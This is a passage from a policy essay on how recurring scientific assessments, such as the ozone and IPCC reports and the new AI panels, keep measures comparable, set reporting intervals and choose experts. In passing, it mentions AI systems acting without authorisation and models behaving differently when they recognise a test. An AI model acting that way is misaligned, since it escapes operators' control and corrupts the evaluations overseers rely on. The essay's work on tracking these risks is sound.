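The 2010 revision is harder to interpret because the measure changed. The 2006 dates rested mainly on when chlorine and bromine would fall back to 1980 levels, whereas the 2010 dates came from models of ozone. Greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone, so ozone can reach its 1980 level while some of the excess chlorine is still there. Part of the apparent improvement between 2006 and 2010 therefore came from the change of measure.

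The 2006 edition of the ozone assessment warned that a return to pre-1980 ozone levels would not be due solely to the decline of the controlled chemicals. According to NOAA, the panel defined full recovery separately, as the point when those chemicals no longer significantly affect ozone, and said this might not come at the same time as a return to the old levels. Separating the cause from the outcome lets scientists give a date for each, now about ten years apart, without arguing about which one is the real recovery.

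The 2066 date may soon change again. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) schedules the full new edition for the end of this year, and its executive summary is already out. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and emissions from chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

A good measure for a series also has to exclude short-term variation, such as the effect of weather on the ozone hole. The World Meteorological Organization, which co-sponsors the assessment, ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) compared its greatest ozone deficit, 36.7 million tons, with a fixed 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring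 of wind that holds cold air over Antarctica, and still judged the long-term recovery to be on track. An annual assessment that tracked only the size of the hole would have wrongly reported success in 2025 and a setback in 2026. Scientists also estimated that with the chemical levels of 2000, the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger. A government can learn much more about its policy from that comparison than from the raw area.

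Comparing editions depends on someone continuing to take the measurements. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, September 2026) reported a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. An AI panel would depend on databases and tests run by universities, charities and companies, most of which have not promised to keep them running for even ten years.

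### Climate: the burning embers

Ozone scientists can measure most of what they care about, but the IPCC has to compare harms as different as dying coral and lost crops, which have no common unit. Since 2001 it has grouped them under five "reasons for concern": harm to unique and threatened systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of damage, total damage worldwide, and large, abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. A diagram shows each concern as a vertical bar against a temperature scale. The bar's colour deepens with warming, in the current version from white (no detectable added risk) through yellow and red to purple (very high risk).

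The bar for unique and threatened systems has changed as follows, with all temperatures converted to warming since the pre-industrial period.

| IPCC report | Finding | What changed in the method |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Warming of about 2.6°C or less would harm several such systems | Temperatures counted from 1990; no "very high" level |
| 2007 | No diagram; the text stated that some risks arise at lower temperatures than the 2001 report had found | Authors published an updated diagram in a journal in 2009 |
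| 2014 | Very high risk at about 2.6°C | Purple level added; temperatures counted from 1986–2005, with a pre-industrial scale alongside |
| 2018 (special report on 1.5°C) | Very high risk between 1.5 and 2°C | Pre-industrial scale |
| 2022 | Very high risk at 1.5°C, with a range of 1.2 to 2°C | Formal elicitation of the authors' judgements |

The threshold for high risk from large, abrupt changes moved even further, from around 4°C in the 2014 report to 2.5°C in the 2018 report and between 1.5 and 2.5°C in the 2022 report. The 2018 report based its change on new observations and models of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

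Over 20 years of IPCC reports, experts have clearly come to expect serious harm at lower temperatures than they once did. This is probably the most important thing a non-specialist could learn from the reports, and no single edition could have shown it. It is harder to tell how much of the shift came from evidence. The first and third rows of the table can't be compared directly, because the 2001 scale had no purple level. The colours also record judgements, and for years readers could not see how the authors had reached them.

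Zinta Zommers, Philippe Marbaix and colleagues discussed this weakness in a 2020 review of the diagrams and called for a standard procedure. The IPCC had already tried one in its 2019 report on land. Authors first judged individually where each change of colour began and ended, then compared answers, discussed the evidence and revised their judgements. The 2022 report gives a range, a midpoint and a confidence level for each change, and its supplementary tables link the judgements to the literature. A later panel can therefore check a threshold by consulting the studies behind it. The 2001 authors could have done the same with little extra work, and an AI panel should do it from its first edition, since nobody can reconstruct the reasoning of a meeting 20 years later.

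### Why AI is harder to track

A panel that follows particular AI models will have almost nothing to compare from one edition to the next because developers replace them within months, whereas a chemical such as CFC-11 is the same in 2026 as it was in 1987. The panel can solve this by following the best model available at each date, but only if one test works on all of them.

Most tests can distinguish between AI models for only a few years. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%, and in about three years the test went from nearly too hard to be useful to nearly too easy. Because it has only 198 questions, a score of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and a later model that scores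 97% may not be better. Scores on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A panel that reported every six years would probably miss the whole useful life of either test.

Scores on the same test can stop being comparable within months, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Four months after the UN panel gave the top score as 45%, Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, but that model could use tools, such as a program for running code. The exam's makers have meanwhile released a refined version with only 1,000 questions. A reader in 2035 who finds three scores for the exam will need to know the date, the version and the tools allowed for each one.

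To prevent models from memorising answers, researchers have kept questions private and built constantly changing tests in which a model has to carry out a task rather than answer a quiz. Both methods make individual results more trustworthy but make a long series harder to maintain. Outsiders can't check whether a private test has become easier, and a test that changes every year sets a new baseline each time.

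A more durable option is to measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, in hours of human work. This scale has no upper limit, and an official in 2040 will still understand the unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The UN panel relies on such work when it reports that this length doubles every four to seven months.

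However, the number depends heavily on choices that headlines leave out. Requiring success four times out of five rather than half the time can cut the task length to about a quarter. Most of the tasks have clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate, while real jobs often have neither. The set also contains few very long tasks, because paying experts to spend a week on each is expensive, so the estimates are least certain for the best models, which matter most. Even a perfect figure would measure only capability, so a government could not learn from it whether anybody had been harmed.

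METR handled one change of measure well. When it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it also recalculated the results for earlier models, so readers could see how much the new tasks changed those results.

### A definition that keeps moving

The UN panel called AI "a moving target" in its July report because the term has referred first to rule-based systems, then to machine learning and now to generative models and agents. The panel then defined AI broadly as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs.

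Two weeks later, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compared this wording with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision replaced these with "explicit or implicit objectives" and no longer described systems as designed to operate with some level of autonomy. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024. The UN panel dropped it again and also left out objectives. Salvaggio objects that each version except the EU's further obscures the role of people, and that policies based on the UN wording will overlook the developers who are responsible for what their systems do.

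The criticism is right about the wording but overstates the consequences. A definition that sets the scope of a report doesn't have to assign blame. The panel discusses responsibility elsewhere, and Salvaggio quotes its finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. The new wording also suits a long series of reports because it doesn't depend on any one technical design, and because it adds "actions" to the list of outputs, which covers agents that send messages or run programs. Salvaggio accepts that some imprecision may help policies survive changes in technology.

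Having four definitions in seven years is a bigger concern for comparison across editions, because each would give a different count of almost anything. A survey of AI in public services, for instance, could find fewer systems only because an official no longer counts older software with hand-written rules. Bengio and colleagues avoid some of this problem by covering only general-purpose AI, but the boundary of that category will also move as companies build such models into ordinary products.

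No panel can settle the definition of AI for decades, but it can state exactly what each measure covers so that the measures don't depend on that definition. For example, "the five highest-scoring models on sale to the public at the evidence cut-off" will mean the same in 2040 as it does now, even if people use the term "AI" differently.

### How to keep a series comparable

The ozone panel's practice suggests dividing the questions into two groups. A small, stable core covers outcomes for people and institutions, such as deaths, jobs and control over important systems, because governments will care about these whatever the technology looks like. A rotating group covers current systems, including what the best models can do and which safeguards work on them. The AI panel can rewrite the rotating group for every edition, but it should rarely change the core, and only after announcing the change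 one edition ahead and explaining why.

When a measure has to change, the panel needs an overlap edition that reports the old and new measures for the same period. Suppose the old definition of a serious incident gives 40 cases for 2028, and a new, broader definition gives 60. In 2029 the new definition gives 75. Without the overlap, readers would see an 88% rise, from 40 to 75. The overlap shows them that incidents rose by 25%, from 60 to 75, and that the rest of the apparent increase came from the change in definition.

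The same idea works for tests of AI models, with some extra statistics. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues put many tests on one scale by treating each score as the result of a contest between a model's capability, C, and a test's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here k describes how sharply a test separates weaker models from stronger ones. If enough models have taken both an old test and a new one, the equation can place both tests on the same scale, even when no model gets a useful score on every test. The scale has no natural unit, and it relies on the assumption that one number can sum up a model's abilities. This method works for tracking general progress, but a panel should not use it to link two tests of different dangerous skills.

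Overlap also requires models that are still available years later. Companies withdraw old models, but a panel can keep its own copies of a few open-weight ones, along with the software needed to run them. Assessors in 2035 could then try a new test on systems from 2026. Storing the copies costs little, but it has to be done while the files are still available.

Finally, a panel needs a written rule for retiring a measure, so that it can't quietly drop one whose results have become embarrassing. Four grounds seem sufficient:

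- The best systems have scored above 90% of the possible maximum in two successive editions.
- Researchers have shown that models had seen the answers, or that they behave differently when they recognise the test.
- The organisation that collected the data has stopped.
- A better measure of the same thing exists, and the panel has published at least one overlap edition.

If the data stop without warning, the old and new measures cannot overlap, so the panel should mark a break in the series and not join the two parts. The panel should never retire a measure because its values are low. A count of zero mass-casualty incidents caused by AI over 20 years would be one of the most useful results it could report.

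### A register of five questions

A panel can keep a public register that lists each question with its measure and known weaknesses. The version below has four core questions and one rotating question.

| Question | Group | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much serious harm do AI systems cause? | Core | Incidents per year involving a death, a serious injury or a loss above a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation, in two named databases | Reporting improves as public attention grows |
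| Does AI reduce employment? | Core | Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in a fixed list of exposed occupations, relative to the same age group in other work, in ten named countries | Occupations change, and other causes affect young workers |
| How much does AI help people without training do something dangerous? | Core | Difference in success rate between people with and without AI on a harmless substitute task, in a randomised trial | The substitute may be easier than the real thing |
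| Do operators keep control of their systems? | Core | Confirmed cases in which a system acted without authorisation, and the median time until somebody stopped it | Companies may not detect or report cases |
| How long a task can the best public models complete? | Rotating | Task length at 50% and at 80% success, on a named version of a task set | Mostly software; few very long tasks |

The employment question shows what a register would add to the existing reports. The UN panel cites a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of young Americans in exposed occupations and near-zero effects in Denmark, and concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, while the Danish research covered workers of all ages in 11 occupations. Until somebody applies one measure to both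 countries, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the labour markets or from how the studies were designed.

The question about dangerous help needs the most careful wording. The substitute task will have to change as laboratory methods and models improve, so the register lets the task vary but always compares people who have AI with people who don't. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second succeed, the difference is ten percentage points, and a later edition can report the same measure for another task. These differences are only roughly comparable across tasks, because AI can't raise the success rate much on a very easy or very hard one. The panel should therefore run the old and new tasks together in one trial before dropping the old one.

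The register's count of control incidents needs a fixed definition, because a count based on one of the two existing definitions of loss of control would be useless to readers who use the other. The criterion "acted without authorisation" is narrower than either, but two coders working from the same incident file should usually agree on whether it applies. The panel could test this in each edition by having new staff recode a sample of old cases without seeing the earlier answers. If they classify many cases differently, the standard has drifted, and the panel should correct the old figures before announcing a trend.

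## Setting the interval between reports

Officials keep using each edition of a report until the next one replaces it, and its evidence gets older in the meantime. Let T be the interval between editions and L the production lag, both in months. An edition's newest evidence is L months old on the day of publication and L + T months old just before the next edition comes out. A reader who opens the report on a random day will find that its newest evidence is, on average, L + T/2 months old.

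| | Yearly AI report | Seven-yearly report |
|---|---|---|
| Interval (T) | 12 months | 84 months |
| Production lag (L) | 2 months | 12 months |
| Age of the newest evidence | 2 to 14 months | 12 to 96 months |
| Average age | 8 months | 54 months |
| Doublings of AI task length in that time | 1.1 to 2 | 7.7 to 13.5 |

The last row uses the doubling time of four to seven months from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On an average day, the yearly report describes systems that manage tasks only a quarter to a half as long as those current systems can manage. For the seven-yearly report, the gap would be at least 200-fold. The trend can't be relied on for that long, but even if it slowed sharply, the report would describe systems that people had stopped using.

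A panel can use the doubling time of AI capability to estimate how fast its description of AI systems goes out of date, but it can infer very little from it about how fast harm is growing. Risk also depends on how a system is used, who has access to it, which safeguards work and how well the possible victims can defend themselves. In the UN panel's example from medicine, health workers use general-purpose AI to save time on paperwork, while members of the public ask the same systems about their symptoms, where a mistake can do far more harm. The effect of a doubling also depends on where it starts. Suppose a certain cyberattack takes a skilled person 40 hours. An AI system that goes from five-hour to ten-hour tasks has hardly changed the danger of that attack, while one that goes from 30-hour to 60-hour tasks may have changed it a great deal.

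### A simple rule and what it leaves out

Short intervals keep the evidence fresh, but every edition costs money and the time of experts who have other jobs. Suppose an edition costs C, and suppose that each month of age in the evidence costs society k per month, through worse decisions. The average cost per month is then

C/T + k(L + T/2)

The first term falls as the interval grows, and the second rises. The derivative with respect to T is −C/T² + k/2, and setting it to zero gives the cheapest interval:

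T = √(2C/k)

If an edition costs 72 units and k is 1, the best interval is 12 months. At that interval, the panel spends six units a month, and society loses another six a month because the evidence ages between editions.

Because of the square root, the best interval shrinks more slowly than the evidence speeds up. If evidence moves 16 times as fast, k is 16 times as large, but the best interval is only a quarter as long. So if seven years were right for climate science, and AI evidence moved 16 times as fast, an AI panel with equally expensive editions should report every 21 months. A yearly report would make sense only if the evidence moved 49 times as fast or the editions were cheaper. The UN panel's editions are much cheaper, since its first report has about 60 pages, while the IPCC's sixth set of reports ran to roughly 8,000.

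The interval also doesn't need to be exact. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the part of the cost that depends on T by only 25%. Choosing 15 months when 12 would be ideal raises it by 2.5%, too little to justify a long negotiation.

The formula for T does not include the lag. Whatever interval a panel chooses, it still incurs a loss of kL every month, so it has to reduce the lag separately. The lag is often the better place to start, since cutting it by one month lowers the average age of the evidence as much as shortening the interval by two months.

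The model leaves out a good deal. It treats ageing as smooth, although a finding can hold for five years and then be overturned within a week. It uses one value of k for the whole report, although evidence about cyberattacks ages faster than evidence about employment. It also treats the cost of an edition as fixed, whatever the interval, but a longer gap leaves more literature to read, and a very short one leaves no time for outside review. Finally, it omits the time officials need to read each edition.

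The most serious omission when setting the interval is the date of the decision the report will inform. Old evidence does harm when somebody acts on it, and many governments make decisions on a fixed schedule. If a decision is made every five years, a panel that reports three months before each one serves its readers better than a panel that reports every three years, out of step with the decisions.

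### Ozone: a fixed calendar and one surprise

The treaty's four-yearly reviews set this kind of calendar for the ozone panel. According to NOAA's timetable for the 2026 edition, scientists commented on a discussion paper in 2024. Chapter teams formed in January and February 2025 and had rough drafts ready by April. Outside experts were to review one draft that autumn and a second in April 2026. Authors could cite a paper only if a journal had accepted it by 1 June 2026, and the full report is due on 31 December.

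The lag is therefore seven months, and over a four-year interval the newest evidence is on average 31 months old. But the executive summary was due in September, three or four months after the cut-off. Releasing the summary first is an easy way to shorten the lag for officials, most of whom will read nothing else. The chapter teams work for about two years in every four, which leaves them time to do some research of their own.

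A fixed schedule cannot anticipate unexpected findings, however. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the ten years before. Governments had reported almost no production since 2010, so somebody was probably making the gas illegally. The ozone panel was already finishing its 2018 edition and could include only a first account, and the next edition was four years away.

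In November 2018 the treaty's parties asked the panel for an extra report on the unexpected emissions. They wanted a preliminary version by the middle of 2019, an update later that year and a final text in 2020. In May 2019 another research team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities had begun inspections. The panel's final report came out in 2021, after new measurements had shown that global emissions were back near their earlier level.

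The staged versions of the extra report gave governments something to discuss while the problem was still growing or had only just begun to ease, so it would be unfair to call the report late. The final text was more useful as a record and for showing gaps in the monitoring network. The avoidable delay came at the start, when the parties took six months to ask for the report because they meet once a year. A panel with the power to start its own briefs could have begun in May.

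### Two biosafety schedules

US law requires the health and agriculture departments to review their list of select agents at least every two years. These are dangerous germs and toxins that laboratories may hold only if they register with the government. A review changes the list only after the departments complete the full rulemaking procedure. In March 2020 they invited comments on a revision. They published their proposals in January 2024 and the final rules in December 2024, which removed the main species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that mostly infects livestock. The process took more than twice the two-year review interval, so a shorter interval would not have changed the list any sooner.

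The health department also had a quicker route. In November 2021 it added laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and Covid-19 to its list with immediate effect, and took comments afterwards. Acting first makes sense because wrongly omitting a virus could do far more harm than wrongly listing one, which burdens a few laboratories for a while. An AI panel could likewise publish a warning after a lighter review than it requires for a reassurance, provided that it labels the warning as provisional.

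The WHO committee on smallpox virus research meets about once a year to hear what the two authorised laboratories have done with the live virus and consider what they want to do next. New proposals arrive every year, so a yearly meeting suits this work. The question of whether to destroy the last stocks of the virus changes more slowly, and a yearly report on it would mostly have repeated the previous one. WHO handled that question separately. It arranged a major review of all the research since 1999, and a group of outside experts examined the results in 2010. Governments debated destruction in 2011 and postponed the decision, as they had before.

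### The IPCC's lengthening cycles

The IPCC has never had a fixed interval between reports. Its member governments negotiate a new timetable for every cycle, and Carbon Brief has compiled how long this took. The last column below is calculated from the publication dates.

| Cycle | Began | Time to agree the timetable | Three main reports | Synthesis report | Time since the last synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
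| First | November 1988 | 7 months | June to August 1990 | August 1990 | – |
| Second | February 1992 | 1 year 4 months | October to December 1995 | December 1995 | 5 years 4 months |
| Third | September 1997 | 1 year 1 month | January to March 2001 | September 2001 | 5 years 9 months |
| Fourth | April 2002 | 1 year 8 months | February to May 2007 | November 2007 | 6 years 2 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | 1 year 5 months | September 2013 to April 2014 | November 2014 | 7 years |
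| Sixth | October 2015 | 1 year 11 months | August 2021 to April 2022 | March 2023 | 8 years 4 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | More than 3 years so far | Not agreed | 2029 | About 6 years |

Every completed interval between IPCC assessments has been longer than the one before. IPCC documents attribute the length of the sixth cycle to the pandemic and an unprecedented number of reports. That explanation is reasonable, but the intervals were already lengthening. The synthesis report adds more delay because it draws on the three main reports. The sixth-cycle report on climate science stopped taking new papers at the end of January 2021, so its evidence was at least 26 months old when the synthesis appeared.

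The global stocktake, created in 2015, draws on the panel's reports every five years, but a seven-year reporting cycle would line up with it only once in 35 years. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes three remedies that governments considered in 2017: a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update after five years, or the existing seven-year cycle with special reports written for each stocktake. The group set up to choose between them deadlocked, and the problem passed to the seventh cycle.

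### The deadlock over the seventh cycle

In January 2024, in Istanbul, governments agreed that the seventh synthesis report should appear in 2029. They could not agree on dates for the three main reports, which cover climate science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to cut emissions. Five more in-person meetings, in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa, also failed to settle the dates. One camp wants all three reports in 2028, before the second stocktake ends that November. The other accepts 2028 for the climate science report but wants the remaining two in 2029.

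*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many rich countries, the small island states and the group of least developed countries have pushed for 2028. These countries argue that governments promised to base the stocktake on the best available science, and that the first stocktake formally invited the IPCC to fit its work to later ones. Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors had attended the first stocktake's workshops and pushed back when countries made unsupported claims. In Carbon Brief's *IPCC meeting in Sofia fails to agree timeline for seventh assessment report*, the climate scientist Friederike Otto said the reports on impacts and mitigation were "really needed" before the stocktake.

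Supporters of the 2028 schedule also deny that it is rushed. Saint Kitts and Nevis pointed out that the seventh cycle has fewer special reports than the sixth. Luxembourg said that the fifth cycle was the proper comparison, since the pandemic had delayed the sixth.

India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time. Their best argument is that some countries have small scientific communities. Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists explains in *Between urgency and inclusion* (Mohite, 2025) that in some countries the same few experts write IPCC chapters and then review the drafts for their governments. Researchers there also find it harder to publish in journals, so a later cut-off would allow more of their work to be included. India told the Sofia meeting that "haste leads to shoddy work". The IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, which leaves less than three years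 for a 2028 report.

In Bangkok, India turned the complaint into three principles, which Bomzan's *IPCC's AR7 Timeline Impasse Persists over 'Science' versus 'Politics' Divide* (2026) sets out: governments should not have to review one draft straight after another, reviews should not overlap with UN climate negotiations, and authors should get a minimum period to absorb the comments before they next meet. Bomzan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries and is sympathetic to this side. The three principles are sensible for any assessment. The scientists leading the reports had already replied to part of the complaint in Lima, where they said they had overlapped the reviews on purpose so that experts could see two related drafts together.

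In Lima, the same leaders offered a compromise with longer reviews and the last report moved to September 2028, but it failed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) described both sides as entrenched. In Bangkok, delegates argued first over whether the timetable belonged on the agenda, then over whether India could show its alternative dates on the screen. On the last day, 23 countries, including Burundi and Tanzania, supported a task group, while 30, including Haiti and Nepal, wanted no text at all. The dispute is therefore not simply between rich countries and poor ones.

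By the end of the Addis Ababa session in October 2026, delegates had reduced seven options to four:

| Option | Climate science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Governments in the IPCC have argued for almost three years over proposed dates that differ by at most ten months for any one report. In December, they postponed the decision again, to the Singapore session in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments decided by the end of 2026. Authors are still drafting to a schedule that would allow approval in mid-2028, but the proposals start to diverge in 2027, when meetings have to be booked and reviews opened.

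Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the comments about inclusion were legitimate. Both points seem right. The worry about small teams is serious, even though oil exporters have raised it too, but ten extra months would do little to address it. Mohite reports that the share of authors from developing countries rose only from 31% in the fifth cycle to 35% in the sixth, the IPCC's longest. Funding for reviewers, and for research in countries that publish little, would probably help more than another postponement.

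The dispute has also excluded some of the people it is supposed to help. The Hangzhou session overran by more than 30 hours, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* notes that many delegations from small islands and the least developed countries had to leave before the final decisions.

Even the 2028 camp's preferred dates are late, which weakens its case. The stocktake began collecting information in November 2026, and its technical phase runs from June 2027 to June 2028. A climate science report in May 2028 would arrive in the last weeks of that phase, and the other two reports would arrive only in time for the final political talks. If the reports come later still, governments can turn to the UN's yearly reports on the gap between climate pledges and targets, or to the International Energy Agency. Hare fears that weaker sources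 would also enter the stocktake.

An AI body can avoid most of this by writing the interval into its founding document and leaving the exact dates to its chair. The General Assembly wrote a yearly summary report into the UN AI Panel's founding document, so each new edition can begin without another vote.

### The AI record so far

The AI Safety Report has produced five publications in under two years. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page dates the interim version to May 2024 and the first full edition to January 2025. A "key update" on capabilities and their implications for risk followed in October 2025. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, appeared on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025). The second edition came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts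 Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). If this pace continues, the third edition should appear in early 2027.

The updates contained real news, such as the second's finding that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, but their timing was odd. Readers got nothing between January and October, then three texts in under four months. An update ten months into a yearly interval lowers the average age of the evidence by less than two months, while one at the halfway point lowers it by three. Bengio said in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* that the aim was to give decision-makers timely information ahead of the second edition. A preview in November may have been welcome to a government preparing for the February summit, but an update in July would have been better for everyone else.

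The UN panel started under much more time pressure. In April 2026, a month after the panel first met, UN News (2026) was still describing subjects the report might cover, such as watermarks for AI-generated content. The preliminary text came out on 1 July, and the United Nations (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, that report is meant to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, so there will be only ten months between the two reports. The AI Safety Report took about seven months from the end of planning to publication. At that speed, the UN panel would have had to settle its outline by October 2026.

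If both bodies keep to these months, governments will receive a report in February, another in May, and then no full edition for nine months. Moving either report three months further from the other would cut the longest wait to six months. The average age of the latest evidence would fall by less than a month, so the change is worth making only if it's easy. It may not be, because both bodies publish for political meetings whose dates they don't control.

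### Combining slow and fast reports

Evidence changes faster on some questions than on others, so any single interval is a compromise. The obvious solution is to publish in layers, with an infrequent full edition, regular updates on the fastest-changing questions, and a short brief when something important happens. The table gives one possible division.

| Layer | When | Contents | Outside review |
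|---|---|---|---|
| Full edition | Every three to five years | All questions, with definitions and methods | Two rounds over several months |
| Update | Every year | Current systems and safeguards, and new data on the core measures | One round of about four weeks |
| Brief | After a trigger | One question | A few named specialists, within a week or two |

The interval formula applies to each layer separately. Suppose four years is right for the full edition. If an update costs a tenth as much and covers evidence that changes 16 times as fast, its best interval is 48 months divided by √160, or a little under four months. The formula doesn't account for reviewers' willingness to work that often, and few would agree to it. Still, the result suggests that a yearly update on AI capabilities is somewhat too infrequent.

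Climate science now has yearly updates alongside its slower full assessments, though the IPCC didn't plan this. Since 2023, Piers Forster of the University of Leeds and colleagues, many of them IPCC authors, have published a yearly update of the main climate indicators using the methods of the IPCC's sixth assessment. Anyone who needs a current figure for human-caused warming can use this update, and the IPCC can spend longer on the questions that need 700 authors.

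One problem with layers is that briefs get the lightest review, yet a brief about a dramatic event may attract the most readers. Another is that the same people may end up writing everything. A panel should give the updates to a small separate team, and each brief should state which findings of the last full edition it changes, if any.

### Defining a trigger

A brief needs a trigger, which is a condition, written down in advance, that obliges the panel to publish. Without one, the panel has to decide in the middle of a controversy whether an event deserves its attention, and either choice will look political. The UN panel's brief on the break-in at Hugging Face was plainly justified, but the next case may be less clear. Good triggers are events that an outsider can also observe and date. An AI panel could use these:

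- A measure in its register moves outside the range that the last edition gave for it.
- An incident passes a fixed threshold, such as ten deaths, or a system that acted without authorisation for more than a day before anybody stopped it.
- A developer holds back a model because it exceeds the company's own risk limits. The UN panel reports that leading developers have begun to do this.
- Two independent teams publish results that contradict a main finding of the last edition.

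A threshold that is too sensitive will trigger briefs when nothing has changed. Suppose a panel checks five measures every month, and each reading has a 5% chance of crossing its limit through random error. That makes 60 readings a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the panel waits until a measure crosses its limit twice in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance drops to about 14%. Waiting for the second reading adds a month's delay, which is acceptable for a trend in employment but much too slow for an ongoing incident, so the two kinds of trigger need different rules.

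The rules should also name the person who declares that a condition has been met. The CFC-11 case suggests that this should be somebody inside the panel, such as a co-chair, rather than a meeting of governments. Any five members could have the right to demand a decision within a week. A deadline of perhaps 30 days after the declaration would keep the brief short. If the evidence is still too thin by then, the panel can publish half a page listing what it is waiting for, as the ozone panel did at greater length with its preliminary versions.

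### Signs that the interval is wrong

Panels rarely choose the right interval at the first attempt, but they can watch for signs that it is wrong. Exhausted authors are the clearest sign that the interval is too short or the edition too big. The sixth-cycle report on climate science had 234 unpaid authors, who had to answer about 78,000 review comments in writing, more than 300 per person. A seven-year cycle makes that workload bearable. An AI panel should record how many authors leave before an edition is finished and how many decline to join the next, and ask them why. If good authors leave after one edition, the panel will soon consist of the people with the most free time.

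Superficial review is harder to detect from outside because a report can list a hundred reviewers who each had three days. The panel could publish how many days reviewers had, what share of them replied, and how many comments they made per page. A fall in all three from one edition to the next would mean that the schedule had reduced the checking. The reviewers' countries matter too, since a short deadline favours large institutions with staff to spare. India's point about back-to-back reviews applies more strongly to a body that reports every year.

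Repeated text suggests that an edition came too soon, although a stable core of questions should produce similar tables, and unchanged findings are still worth reporting. A useful test is to count how many of the main conclusions rest on any evidence published since the last cut-off. If only one in five does, the panel could have issued a ten-page update instead. It should apply the test chapter by chapter, since there may be no new evidence on employment in a year when the chapter on cyberattacks needs rewriting.

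The signs that an interval is too long appear outside the panel. Officials start to cite consultants, newspapers or company reports because the official assessment is out of date. Authors publish their own corrections in journals, as IPCC scientists did in 2009 with the diagram of climate risks. Triggered briefs become so frequent that readers have to piece together the current position from six or seven documents. A panel that issues more than three or four briefs a year on the same subject should move that subject into the regular update and bring the update forward.

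## Choosing and replacing the experts

Two panels can read the same studies and reach different conclusions because their members differ. An assessment's organizers therefore have to decide who nominates the experts, which fields and countries they come from, how long they serve, how many leave at once, and which outside interests disqualify someone.

### Who nominates

At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. For the sixth assessment cycle, the bureau chose 721 of 2,858 nominees. If a government loses interest, observer organisations can still nominate experts from its country. In 2025, after the US government had stopped attending IPCC meetings, a network of American universities with observer status nominated American authors.

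The UN let people apply directly through an open call, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technology. Guterres gave the General Assembly one list of 40 names for 40 places, so governments that disliked a few of the names had no other candidates to compare them with.

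Developing countries wanted governments to have more say in the nominations, Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations. The resolution calls only for "due consideration" of governments' nominees, a phrase open to many interpretations.

The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, according to Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*. The American complaint about transparency has some merit. The UN published its criteria (expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by region and gender) but did not explain how the reviewers weighed them. It could publish the scoring scheme and the make-up of the shortlist without naming anyone it rejected. In a speech quoted by the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, the US representative also objected to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". No selection procedure can satisfy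 that objection, because a panel drawn from every region will include citizens of such countries.

### Fields and countries

Researchers have studied the make-up of the IPCC more closely than that of any other assessment body. Miriam Gay-Antaki and Diana Liverman found in 2018 that women's share of its authorship rose from less than 5% in 1990 to more than 20% in later reports. Many of the more than 100 women authors they surveyed said that colleagues had treated them well and that they had influenced the text, but others described barriers related to their nationality, race, field or command of English, as well as their gender.

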